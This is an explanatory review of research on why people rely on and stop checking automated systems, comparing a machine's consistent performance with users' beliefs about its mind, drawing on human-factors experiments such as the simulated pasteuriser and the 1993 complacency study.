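# What Drives Reliance on Automated Systems: Consistent Behaviour or Beliefs about a Machine's Mind

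## What do reliance, vigilance, consistency and belief in a machine mind mean?

People who use an automated system have to decide how far to rely on it and how closely to check it, whether it is an autopilot holding an aircraft's course, software screening luggage or a chatbot answering a question about tax. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have examined that decision since at least the 1970s, largely because people sometimes rely on machines too much and sometimes too little. Lee and See give examples of both in *Trust in automation*. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

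People now face the same decision in ordinary life when they use chatbots. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether she needs a visa for a six-hour stopover, and it answers no. She can book the flight, or she can spend ten minutes on the embassy's website first. One explanation for her choice is the chatbot's past behaviour. She books because it has answered dozens of her travel questions and the answers proved correct. Another explanation is her beliefs about the chatbot. If she thinks it understands her question, or even cares whether she ends up stranded, she may book for that reason, and she might have done so on the first day she used it. The difference matters because, if such beliefs drive reliance, a company could make people check less by giving its product a warmer voice, without making it more accurate.

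### Trust, reliance and vigilance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or automated agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, in which she acts on a system's output or leaves a task to it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats overreliance on language models, which includes accepting a wrong output, as behaviour rather than a feeling.

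Lee and See connect trust and reliance using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often get in the way. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on a system they don't trust. The traveller may think the chatbot is hopeless on visas but book anyway because the fare expires in five minutes. She would report low trust on a questionnaire, even though a log of her actions would show reliance. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, warn that busy participants in laboratory studies may fall back on the automation because they have no attention to spare. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, likewise note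 that people receiving AI advice sometimes have to use a system they do not trust highly.

How closely trust and reliance match seems to vary between studies. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites research in which reported trust and behaviour were closely related, and other research in which they diverged so much that the investigators coined the term "trust reliance paradox". Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) report a result between these extremes in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them advice under ChatGPT's name, and let them change their answers. Participants who reported more trust in the advice also tended to take more of it, with a correlation of 0.58. That is a strong relationship by the standards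 of psychology, but it leaves about two thirds of the variation in advice-taking unexplained.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. It recounts how, in 1943, the British authorities asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people spend two hours watching a clock he had built, whose hand moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. The share of double jumps they noticed fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. With automated systems, the rare stimulus is usually the machine's own failure, so vigilance here means sustained checking for a system's errors. A person can rely on a system and stay vigilant, like a driver who lets the car steer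 but keeps watching the road. Researchers speak of complacency when a person checks less than the situation warrants and so misses failures.

### How researchers measure them

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Kohn and colleagues found sixteen types of self-report measure in use, including a much-cited twelve-item checklist, but researchers most commonly wrote their own scale, often a single item asking how much the participant trusts the system. That makes results hard to compare across studies.

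Behavioural measures depend on the task. Where a machine controls something, researchers count how often the operator takes over manually. Kohn and colleagues cite a proposal that operators dislike switching between automatic and manual control, so a takeover would signal distrust strong enough to overcome that reluctance. Where a machine gives advice, researchers compare it with the user's decisions. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two ratios for this. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed her answer to match the advice. Suppose a user answers ten questions, the advice differs from her first answer on four, and she switches on two of those. Her agreement fraction is 80%, but in six of the eight matches her first answer already agreed with the advice. Her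 switch fraction, 50%, is a much better measure of the advice's influence. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, the advice conflicted with the first answer on about 39% of trials, and participants switched on 58% of those.

For numerical estimates, the corresponding measure is the weight of advice, which is how far the user moves her estimate toward the advice divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 140 has given the advice a weight of 40%.

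These figures don't show whether the user was right to follow the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* measures that with two other ratios. The first is how often users switched to the advice when their initial answer was wrong and the advice was right. The second is how often they kept their initial answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. A user who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, which is a clear case of overreliance.

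Researchers measure vigilance by the share of failures that people catch, or by how often they check, such as by opening the source document, sampling the raw data or glancing at a gauge. The share caught can mislead on its own, since a user who rejects every answer catches every error. Hemmerich and colleagues therefore recommend measures from signal detection theory, which also count false alarms. These measures separate sensitivity (a person's ability to tell good output from bad) from the response criterion (their readiness to object). A fall in the catch rate may reflect a change in either one.

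### Five meanings of consistency

"Consistent" can refer to at least five properties of a system, and a user may respond to one and ignore another.

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. Automation researchers usually call this reliability, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use that word for a set of properties that they define independently of accuracy.

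A system is steady if its accuracy stays the same over time, whether that accuracy is high or low. For example, two systems might each answer 100 questions in ten blocks of ten. One gets six right in every block, and the other alternates between four and eight. Both are 60% accurate overall, but only the first is steady. A system that is right 20% of the time every week is also steady.

Predictability is how well a user can foresee what the system will do and where it will fail. It can pull against steadiness. Suppose the user would get half the questions right on her own. If she follows the steady system throughout, she gets 60. Now suppose that the alternating system's weak blocks are all about tax and its strong blocks all about geography, and that she has noticed. She follows it on geography, does the tax questions herself, and expects 65. If she cannot tell the blocks apart, following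 it throughout brings her back to 60. And the steady system is opaque in its own way: she knows that six answers in ten will be right and has no idea which six. (Rabanser and colleagues also measure something they call predictability, but theirs is whether an AI agent's stated confidence matches its success. A user could ignore that confidence figure entirely.)

Another kind of consistency is run-to-run consistency, which means giving the same answer to the same question each time. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks five times. For each task they took the share of successful runs, *p*, computed (2*p* − 1)², and averaged the results. An agent that always solves 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40 scores 1. An agent that solves every task on three runs out of five scores 0.04, although both agents are 60% accurate. Scores were low for all the models, including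 recent ones, because agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. The measure only distinguishes success from failure, so two different wrong answers count as consistent.

Internal consistency is the absence of contradictions within one answer. If the chatbot begins by telling the traveller she needs no visa and ends by quoting the fee for one, at least one of those statements is misleading, and she can see the problem without knowing anything about visas. Finding no contradiction tells her much less, because a wrong answer can also be internally consistent.

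Some of these properties are much easier for a user to observe than others. A user can spot a contradiction by reading and test run-to-run consistency by asking again. To judge accuracy, she has to find out the truth afterwards, and to judge steadiness, she has to keep doing so for weeks. People who judge a system by its past behaviour can therefore use only the part they saw.

### What people believe about a machine's mind

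Mind attribution means judging that something has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) is an influential study of how people make these judgements. It analysed 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time, including an infant, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. A typical survey asked about one of 18 capacities, for instance which character was more capable of feeling pain. Capacities that rose and fell together across the characters formed two groups, Experience and Agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and other feelings, while Agency included self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. A character could rate high on one and low on the other. For example, respondents gave God much Agency and little Experience.

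Colombatto and colleagues applied the same division to ChatGPT, with "intelligence" in place of agency. Their participants rated ten capacities of each kind on a scale from 1 to 100. Intelligence items such as reasoning, planning and knowing averaged 59, and experience items such as fear, hope and pleasure averaged 12. Most people seem able to regard a chatbot as fairly intelligent without thinking it feels much.

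Consciousness doesn't fit neatly under either Experience or Agency. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray and colleagues, 2007) lists each capacity's loadings, which show how closely it is associated with each dimension. Hunger loads 0.97 on Experience and 0.15 on Agency, and self-control shows nearly the reverse. Consciousness loads 0.71 on Experience and 0.69 on Agency. The survey described it as "having experiences and being aware of things", which respondents could read as a question about feeling or about thinking. So when someone calls a chatbot conscious, it isn't clear which they mean. Colombatto and colleagues asked about consciousness separately, before the twenty other capacities, and the answers correlated with both kinds of rating, more strongly with experience. If belief in a machine's intelligence made people rely on it more, and belief in its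 feelings made them rely on it less, a consciousness question alone could show no effect because the two would cancel out.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argue in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that it is premature to conclude that people sort mental life into two parts. Gray and colleagues drew that conclusion from average ratings of 13 characters, and their result may describe how people tell those characters apart more than how they think about minds. The objection is fair, but research on reliance needs only the weaker claim that people judge thinking and feeling separately, which the ChatGPT ratings support.

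### What each explanation predicts

Two systems could produce word-for-word identical output while users believe that only one of them thinks and feels. If behaviour drives reliance, people will follow the two equally often and check them equally closely. If beliefs about a machine's mind drive reliance, how often people follow the systems or how closely they check them will differ. If a single system becomes less accurate, the behavioural explanation predicts that reliance will fall and checking will rise as users notice. The belief explanation, in its pure form, predicts little change as long as users still see the same mind in the system. Neither explanation has to account for all reliance, and Colombatto and colleagues describe mental-state attributions as only one of several determinants of trust.

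A survey cannot separate the explanations, because people whom a system has served well may come to think it intelligent as a result. An experiment could, if it varied the system's consistency and people's beliefs about its mind independently. Participants would answer questions with an assistant's advice and learn after each one whether the advice was right. Half would get the system with a steady 60% accuracy and half the one that alternates between 40% and 80%. Within each half, a coin toss would decide whether a participant read that the assistant has feelings and inner awareness or that it has neither. Both descriptions would describe its skill the same way, and its name, voice and wording would stay the same, since human-like design may affect people whatever they believe. The table gives invented switch fractions for three possible outcomes.

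| Outcome | Steady, no mind | Steady, mind | Alternating, no mind | Alternating, mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only behaviour matters | 60% | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Only belief matters | 45% | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| Belief softens the effect of unsteadiness | 60% | 60% | 40% | 55% |

The bottom row describes an interaction in which people treat the two descriptions alike while the system is steady, but forgive a period of poor performance more readily if they think of the system as a mind. An experiment that varied only the description and used only a steady system would miss this. The same design should also count the errors participants catch, because a description could change how closely people check the system's advice without changing how much they follow it.

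Consistent behaviour and beliefs about a machine's mind are hard to separate in participants' thinking. The belief that a system is competent is a belief about its mind, close to "knowing" and "reasoning" on Colombatto and colleagues' list, but anyone would also form it after seeing a long run of right answers. Lee and See observe that people infer a system's inner workings from its performance, and also estimate its performance from how they think it works. Some researchers add to the confusion by asking participants how accurate a system is and counting the answer as trust, a measure that Kohn and colleagues caution against relying on alone. Telling people that an adviser is good doesn't separate the two factors either. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way towards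 advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, and 48% when it suggested high quality. People who move further after hearing that an adviser is good may be picturing a capable mind or a good record, and researchers can't tell which from the size of the move.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that intelligence ratings may work as a stand-in for a system's reliability. In their own data, though, the correlation between these ratings and the accuracy of the advice was only 0.05. This is weaker evidence against the idea than it looks, because the task as they describe it gave feedback only on attention checks. Participants therefore had little means of finding out how often the advice was right, and they may have brought their opinion of ChatGPT with them, from earlier use or from its reputation. To separate judgements of competence from judgements of reliability, researchers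 need to ask about perceived accuracy separately and test whether intelligence ratings still predict reliance among people who think the system equally accurate. Attributions of experience allow a cleaner test, because correct answers about populations are no sign that a system feels hope or fear. Some overlap remains even there, since Colombatto and colleagues speculate that people may regard an emotional machine as volatile, and a user who holds back for that reason is worrying about predictability.

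## Does trust in a machine follow its record?

Much of the evidence on this question comes from a simulated dairy. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, had people run a computer model of a plant that pasteurises milk, and asked them repeatedly how far they trusted one part of it, a pump that could run under manual or automatic control. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant in new software and repeated the work with Japanese students. (This is Jieun Lee, not the John Lee who wrote with See and with Moray.)

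### The pasteuriser experiments

In Jieun Lee's version, raw milk flows from a vat through a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85°C goes to the output tank, colder milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator sets the heating by hand. She can type in target rates for the pump, which controls how fast the milk moves, or switch on a controller that sets them for her. She has to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the vat, because an empty vat shuts down the plant.

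The experimenters then introduced faults. The pump's flow and its display could each be accurate, wrong by a constant amount or wrong by a random amount, giving nine versions of the plant. In the rebuilt version, a constant control fault made the pump run 10% faster than requested. A random control fault scattered the flow around the requested rate with a standard deviation of 2%, so the error was usually much smaller. But an operator who spots the constant fault can get the flow she wants by requesting a little less, whereas she can't correct for the random one.

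Operators rated the pump after each run. Muir took the framework for the questions from research on relationships between people, in which trust begins with predictability (the partner acts as before), then develops into dependability (the partner is a reliable person) and finally faith (the partner will come through in new situations). She expected trust in machines to grow in the same order. The questionnaire measured predictability as how well the operator could foresee the pump's behaviour from moment to moment, dependability as whether the operator could count on the pump to do its job, and faith as whether the operator believed it would cope with other system states in the future. Other questions covered overall trust and the pump's competence, meaning whether it worked properly and delivered the requested flow.

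Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent operators thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that made no difference to the plant's overall performance. Random faults lowered trust more than constant ones did, and trust grew over repeated runs with an accurate pump or a constantly wrong one, but not with a randomly wrong one. Operators who came to distrust one function of a component also distrusted its other function, but they didn't extend that distrust to independent components in the same plant. They used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

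These results fit the behavioural explanation of reliance. Operators seem to have tracked each component's reliability separately. Lee and See conclude from these and similar results that a fault's predictability matters as much as its size.

Muir and Moray found, though, that trust developed in the reverse of the order Muir had expected. Of the three ratings, faith best predicted overall trust early on, dependability later, and predictability only at the end. Lee and See suggest this was because operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they had seen much of it, so at first they had only the description to go on. On this reading, trust starts from what people hear about a machine and comes to depend on its record as that record accumulates.

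### What the replications found

The original result about faith came from six male engineering students. Jieun Lee ran the experiment twice more, first with twelve male students and then with six women and six men studying engineering. Five of these 24 people let the plant crash and were excluded from the analysis. In the first replication, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at all four points measured, from the first use of the automatic pump to the end of the experiment. It accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in trust, compared with 42% to 83% for predictability and 26% to 69% for faith. In the second replication, dependability was the best predictor at three of the four points, but faith was the best at the end of training, with predictability close behind. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the published version of this work as a failed replication in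 its entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*.

This is weaker evidence against the idea that predictability drives trust than it may seem. Operators rated dependability by how far they could count on the pump to do its job, and overall trust by how far they trusted the pump. Those are nearly the same question, so we would expect the answers to match. The ratings also overlapped so heavily in places that the statistics could not separate dependability from predictability, and each analysis used only nine or ten people. The other main finding has a similar problem. In the replications, "responsibility" predicted trust better than competence did, but operators rated responsibility by whether the pump performed the task it was designed for and kept up the volume in the system. Like the dependability rating, this was a judgement of whether the pump worked, not of its character.

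The faults are better evidence, because the experimenter controlled them. In the first replication, mean trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one. In the second it was about 84 and 75, so an unpredictable display lowered trust both times. Unpredictable control did not lower trust in the first replication. Trust averaged about 80 with exact control, 80 with the random fault and 76 with the constant one, and these differences were not statistically significant. The constant fault also went with lower scores on the task (91 against 95 for the random fault), so operators may have been responding to lost milk. Several could tell that something was wrong but not what kind of error it was, and operators who hadn't worked out the pattern could hardly trust a constant fault more for being predictable.

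Predictability may matter more where mistakes have consequences. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied trust in a working rail automation system. They describe accounts in which trust begins with a mental model accurate enough for the operator to understand and predict what the system will do. Jieun Lee cites their finding that predictability was one of the important factors in trust. She suggests that students in a simulation, with no money or safety at stake, can ignore small errors that a rail operator cannot.

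The link between trust and use was also weaker in the replications. Muir and Moray reported a high correlation, but in Jieun Lee's data the correlation between trust and time spent in automatic mode was 0.31 in the first replication and 0.09 in the second, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. People spent 12% of their time in automatic mode in the original study, 64% in the first replication and 27% in the second. Lee attributes the rise to people's greater familiarity with automation since the 1980s. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since her two groups, both recent, differed from each other more than the second differed from the original.

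### Trust against self-confidence

Operators' confidence in their own skill partly explains why trust in a machine doesn't always match use of it. Lee and Moray proposed in 1992 that people choose between manual and automatic control by weighing their trust in the controller against their confidence in doing the job by hand. Lee and See report that later work supported this. Operators tended towards manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust low, and towards automation when the reverse was true. Suppose two operators have seen the same pump perform and both rate their trust in it at 70 out of 100. One rates her own skill at 80 and works by hand, while the other rates hers at 50 and switches the controller on.

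Lee and See describe a navigation aid that made errors. Trust and reliance fell more among drivers in a familiar city, who could use their own knowledge of the streets instead, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

In her second replication, Jieun Lee sorted 90 cases by whether operators' trust in the pump exceeded their self-confidence. When trust was higher, operators spent 31% of their time in automatic mode and made an average of 19 manual adjustments. When self-confidence was higher, they spent 25% of their time in that mode and made 45 adjustments. Lee and Moray would predict this direction, but the difference in time is small, and most people in the study preferred to run the pump themselves.

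People can also misjudge their own record. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the automation's performance was based on participants' own behaviour and exactly matched theirs, yet participants had more confidence in themselves. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites other work in which the gap between trust and self-confidence strongly predicted who took control, and people were generally biased towards trusting themselves. Someone who refuses to use a good machine may therefore have judged it accurately but overrated their own ability. An experimenter who measures only reliance would mistake this for a failure to learn the machine's record.

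### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. Performance is what a system does and has done, including how reliably. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people use it as intended. The traveller who asks a chatbot about her visa might trust it because its earlier answers were right (performance), because it looks up the embassy's rules instead of guessing (process), or because a consumer charity built it to help people like her (purpose). She might trust it less if she learned that an airline built it to sell tickets.

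Trust based on purpose can involve beliefs about intentions. Between people, such trust depends on loyalty and goodwill. Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions of its own, though it embodies those of its designers, and that people may attribute motives to it as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human features such as speech. Believing that the chatbot itself means well requires believing that it has a mind, while a user can believe that the charity meant well without holding that belief.

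Beliefs about a machine's mind might make trust in it harder to shake. According to Lee and See, trust based on an understanding of someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. *Trust in AI Revisited* also describes trust based on perceived intentions as more stable. If this holds for machines, a user who believes a system has good intentions should forgive a failure more readily. But Lee and See take the idea from research on relationships between people, who do have motives.

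Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, came close to testing it. Their participants also ran a pasteurising plant and could hand over the pump. Some handed it to an automatic controller and others to what they believed was another person, but the same controller ran the pump in both conditions. Trust developed similarly in both, and it dropped quickly when performance declined, even among participants who believed a person was in charge.

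Trust was less closely linked to handing over control when participants thought their partner was human. Participants were also more likely to hand over control to a supposed human if they thought that partner saw them as untrustworthy, but this made no difference with the automatic controller. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that operators feel ultimately responsible when they work with a machine but share responsibility with a person. This explanation concerns social roles and might not extend to a machine that people believe can think or feel.

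Surveys of the wider literature also give most weight to performance. Hancock and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled correlations between trust and features of robots. Performance features, such as reliability and failure rate, had an average correlation with trust of 0.34, compared with 0.03 for attributes such as the robot's type, personality and resemblance to a human. The gap was narrower in the experiments they pooled, so attributes have some relevance. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, report that later reviews and meta-analyses found that features of the automation matter most, and they list human-likeness among those features alongside reliability and transparency. None of this work directly measures beliefs about a machine's mind, and a robot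 can look human without anyone supposing that it thinks, so the experiments on human-like cars and agents are also needed.

### Trust as learning

If trust follows a record, it should be possible to write down how each new outcome changes it. A simple version puts trust on a scale from 0 to 1 and counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0:

new trust = old trust + *a* × (outcome − old trust)

Psychologists call this the delta rule. The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between what happened and what the person expected, and *a* is the learning rate, the fraction of the surprise by which her trust changes. With *a* = 0.1 and trust at 0.9, a failure lowers trust by a tenth of 0.9, to 0.81. A success then raises it by only a tenth of 0.19, to 0.829, and each further success adds less. Trust is still at 0.899 after six successes, and only the seventh brings it back above 0.9, to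 0.909.

The rule treats successes and failures alike, but someone who expects success nine times out of ten is much more surprised by a failure than by a success. Trust therefore drops sharply after one error, which often looks like people are punishing a good machine too harshly. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the large drops and small gains cancel out and trust stays around 0.9.

The rule has no term for steadiness, but it still produces a different pattern of trust when a machine is unsteady. Take the two systems from the opening section, one right six times in every ten and the other alternating between four and eight. With *a* = 0.1, average trust in the steady system settles near 0.6, while average trust in the alternating one swings between about 0.5 and 0.7. Trust lags behind performance, so a user who learns this way trusts the alternating system most at the end of a good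 block, just before it gets worse, and least at the end of a bad block, just before it improves.

Lee and See describe an early analysis of this kind, which modelled trust with a continuous version of the delta rule. A fault affected trust most when it occurred, and the effect then faded. The model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' overall patterns of reliance on the automation.

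Strickland and colleagues tested the rule in more detail by reanalysing three experiments in which students classified ships on a display, received an automated recommendation, and then learned whether it was right. After every ship, the students estimated the probability that the automation's next answer would be correct. The automation's accuracy changed without warning, for example from 90% to 30% and back. On average, the estimates moved towards the true accuracy but lagged behind and never fully reached it. The latest outcome had an especially large effect on the estimates.

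Strickland and colleagues then fitted eight models to the estimates of 240 students. A model in which people weigh all past outcomes equally fit poorly. The ordinary delta rule fit better, but it couldn't capture both the sharp reaction to the latest outcome and the slow drift over many trials. The best model in seven of the eight conditions used two delta rules, one slow and one fast. In this model, people report the fast estimate when the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that something has changed. Otherwise they report the slow one.

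In one condition, the average fitted values were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.31 for the threshold. Suppose a learner with these values starts with both estimates at 0.9. After one failure the slow estimate is 0.87 and the fast one 0.59. The gap is below the threshold, so the reported estimate barely moves. After a second failure the estimates are 0.85 and 0.38. The gap now exceeds the threshold, so the reported estimate drops to 0.38. A single success then narrows the gap enough for the reported estimate to jump back to 0.85. Under this model, a user whose trust seems wildly inconsistent is responding to the machine's record in an orderly way.

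Not everyone learned in this way. Among the 83% of students for whom one model was clearly the best, the share best described by a model with no learning reached 47% in the condition where accuracy dipped only from 90% to 70%. The students were also estimating accuracy, which is only one ingredient of trust.

Jieun Lee's driving study measured trust more directly, and there too a single failure did little lasting harm to it. Fifty-six people each took four drives in a simulated car that steered itself, and it failed once, on the third drive. After the second drive 47 said they trusted it, after the failure 43 did, and after a fault-free fourth drive 46 did.

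Trust can follow a machine's record only if the operator sees the outcomes. An operator who loses trust in an automatic pump and takes over by hand no longer observes how the controller would have performed. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust may not recover fully after a machine improves. Trust can therefore stay well below the level the machine's performance justifies, even in an operator who learns correctly from what she sees.

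### Where trust departs from the record

In some experiments, people's trust didn't change even though they saw every outcome. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, asked 80 people to judge whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels, with the colours split 51 to 49. An automated assistant recommended an answer, and participants learned the correct answer after each of 300 trials. The assistant's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Every ten trials, they rated how much they could trust it.

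Under the delta rule, even a slow learner, with *a* = 0.03, should have ended with trust near 0.97 in the improving group and near 0.53 in the declining one, and the two groups' lines should have crossed halfway. Instead, the group that started with an accurate assistant trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust changed detectably over the blocks. Different first impressions alone can't reconcile the delta rule with this result, because after 300 trials at that rate the starting value would have almost no effect. The result fits people who form a view early and stop revising it, like the non-learners among Strickland's students.

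Participants' scores did follow the assistant's accuracy, more closely in the group that started with an accurate assistant. Holland and Neyedli take this as a sign that people kept relying on the assistant and had grown complacent, as people also do when steady automation leads them to miss its failures. Another explanation is that the task was nearly impossible to do by eye, and someone who can only guess loses nothing by following an assistant that is right half the time. Under either explanation, the experiment counts against the idea that trust ratings track current accuracy, but it doesn't support the idea that beliefs about a machine's mind drive reliance, because participants had no obvious reason to think the assistant felt or understood anything.

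What people hear about a machine's record can also affect how accurate they think it is. Zhang and colleagues describe a warehouse simulation in which participants were told that the automation was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate, though it was 75% accurate for everyone. Those who had heard 60% or 75% underestimated its accuracy, and those who had heard 90% came closer to the true figure.

The middle group is the most informative because they had the right figure to begin with and saw evidence that matched it. The delta rule predicts that their estimate should have stayed near 75%, so they must have given failures extra weight. If people learn twice as fast from failures as from successes, their trust in a machine that is right 75% of the time settles at 60%. Using two learning rates makes a record-based account fit this result, but leaves open why failures count for more. Zhang and colleagues mention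 one proposal, that people expect automation to be perfect and so find its errors especially striking.

In the best-known case of people ignoring a machine's bad record, a robot guided 26 participants to a meeting room, and did so badly for half of them (Robinette et al., 2016, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*). Then smoke filled the corridor, an alarm sounded, and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 followed it, even though they could have left the way they had come in. In smaller follow-up tests, most people still did not take the safe route when the robot directed them to a dark room with no visible exit.

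The main result is compatible with a record-based account. In the example above, one failure lowers trust from 0.9 to 0.81, and a person with trust of 0.81 may well still follow the robot when there is smoke around her. Since everyone in both groups followed, the experiment also couldn't detect a drop in trust too small to stop those who had seen the robot fail from following it. The robot also had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, so participants could weigh its stated purpose against one poor performance at a different task. The dark room is harder to explain this way because the robot was visibly failing at the job on its label, though by then participants may have been too rushed to think.

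In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them according to how accurate the chosen forecasts were. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

A high starting point can explain why the model's errors reduced trust in it so much, but not why people would then prefer a forecaster they have just seen do worse. Under the delta rule, someone who sees enough of both ends up trusting the better one more. Participants thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which may be why they switched. If so, they were judging the two by what their errors implied about future performance, and that judgement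 involved a mental capacity, the ability to learn.

Later experiments fit this reading fairly well. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These participants had generally not seen the algorithm err, so people seem to be put off by seeing errors rather than by algorithms as such. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), Berger and colleagues found that once people had become familiar with an algorithm and a human adviser and had seen both err, they relied less on the algorithm. Demonstrating that the algorithm could learn offset this effect of familiarity. The demonstration may have changed people's minds about what the algorithm was capable of, or it may equally have given them a record of improvement that they expected to continue. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that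 people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. A desire for control would explain that result without reference to the algorithm's record or its mind.

Errors on easy items also pose a problem for the simple learning rule. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which these errors reduced trust and reliance more than errors on hard items did, and they attribute this to easy errors being more noticeable. If that is the whole explanation, a record-based account can easily explain the finding, because people can learn only from failures they notice.

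But users may also learn more from an error on an easy task. If a chatbot gets an obscure visa rule wrong, a traveller may conclude only that obscure rules are hard, but if it says that Paris is in Spain, she may start to doubt everything else it has told her. She is treating the error as evidence about how the system works, which Lee and See call process information, and assuming that what is easy for her is easy for the machine. That assumption is sensible for another traveller but may be false for a machine, which can fail at something trivial and still be excellent at visas. Her trust would then follow the machine's record, but she would be interpreting that record through a belief that the machine's abilities are arranged like a person's.

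## Why do people stop checking a machine that performs steadily?

In the pasteuriser experiments, operators monitored the pump less as they came to trust it. That is sensible if the pump works well, but accident investigators have long worried about crews who stop looking altogether. In 1972 an Eastern Airlines L-1011 crashed in clear weather while its crew concentrated on a cockpit light. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, recount that nobody noticed the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending. They also cite a study of NASA's incident reports, which found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of the incidents where its investigators suspected over-reliance on automation. Incident reports can't show why crews stop looking, though, because they cover only flights where something went wrong.

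### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether a machine's steady performance itself makes people check it less. Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple flight simulator. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe what appears to be the main experiment, which involved 24 adults. Each participant used a joystick to keep a target symbol centred in a window, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level, and supervised a computer that monitored four engine gauges.

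Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer on one of the gauges drifted from its normal position. If the computer detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before it returned to normal by itself. The experimenters told participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. They also told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

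The computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some participants (87.5%) and nine for others (about 56%). For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. Participants caught 82% of the computer's failures when its accuracy alternated and 33% when it stayed constant. When accuracy was constant, whether it was high or low made no significant difference to the share of failures participants caught.

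This comparison separates steadiness from accuracy. Over a whole session, the alternating computer caught about 72% of the faults, between the rates of the two steady ones. Yet the people using it had a far higher catch rate than either of the other groups, whereas their rate would have fallen between the other two if people had simply matched their checking to the computer's accuracy. The alternating group also had fewer failures to practise on than the group with the steadily poor computer, an average of 4.5 per block compared with seven, so extra practice doesn't explain its better performance.

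The alternating group caught more failures without taking longer over each one or neglecting the other two jobs. Reaction times were the same, and scores on the joystick and fuel tasks did not differ significantly. The groups also started out alike, with no significant difference in accuracy between steady and alternating conditions in the first ten minutes, but the difference was significant in every block after that. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring. People who had worked with a steady computer then caught more failures than before, but still fewer than the alternating group.

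The effect disappeared when people had only the gauges to monitor. They then caught failures very efficiently whether or not the computer's accuracy varied. Evidently they could see the failures, and something about having other work produced the effect.

Participants had no obvious reason to think the gauge-watching software had thoughts or feelings, so the pattern of its behaviour alone was enough to change how closely they checked it. Beliefs about a machine's mind might still affect how closely people check other systems, but complacency doesn't require such beliefs.

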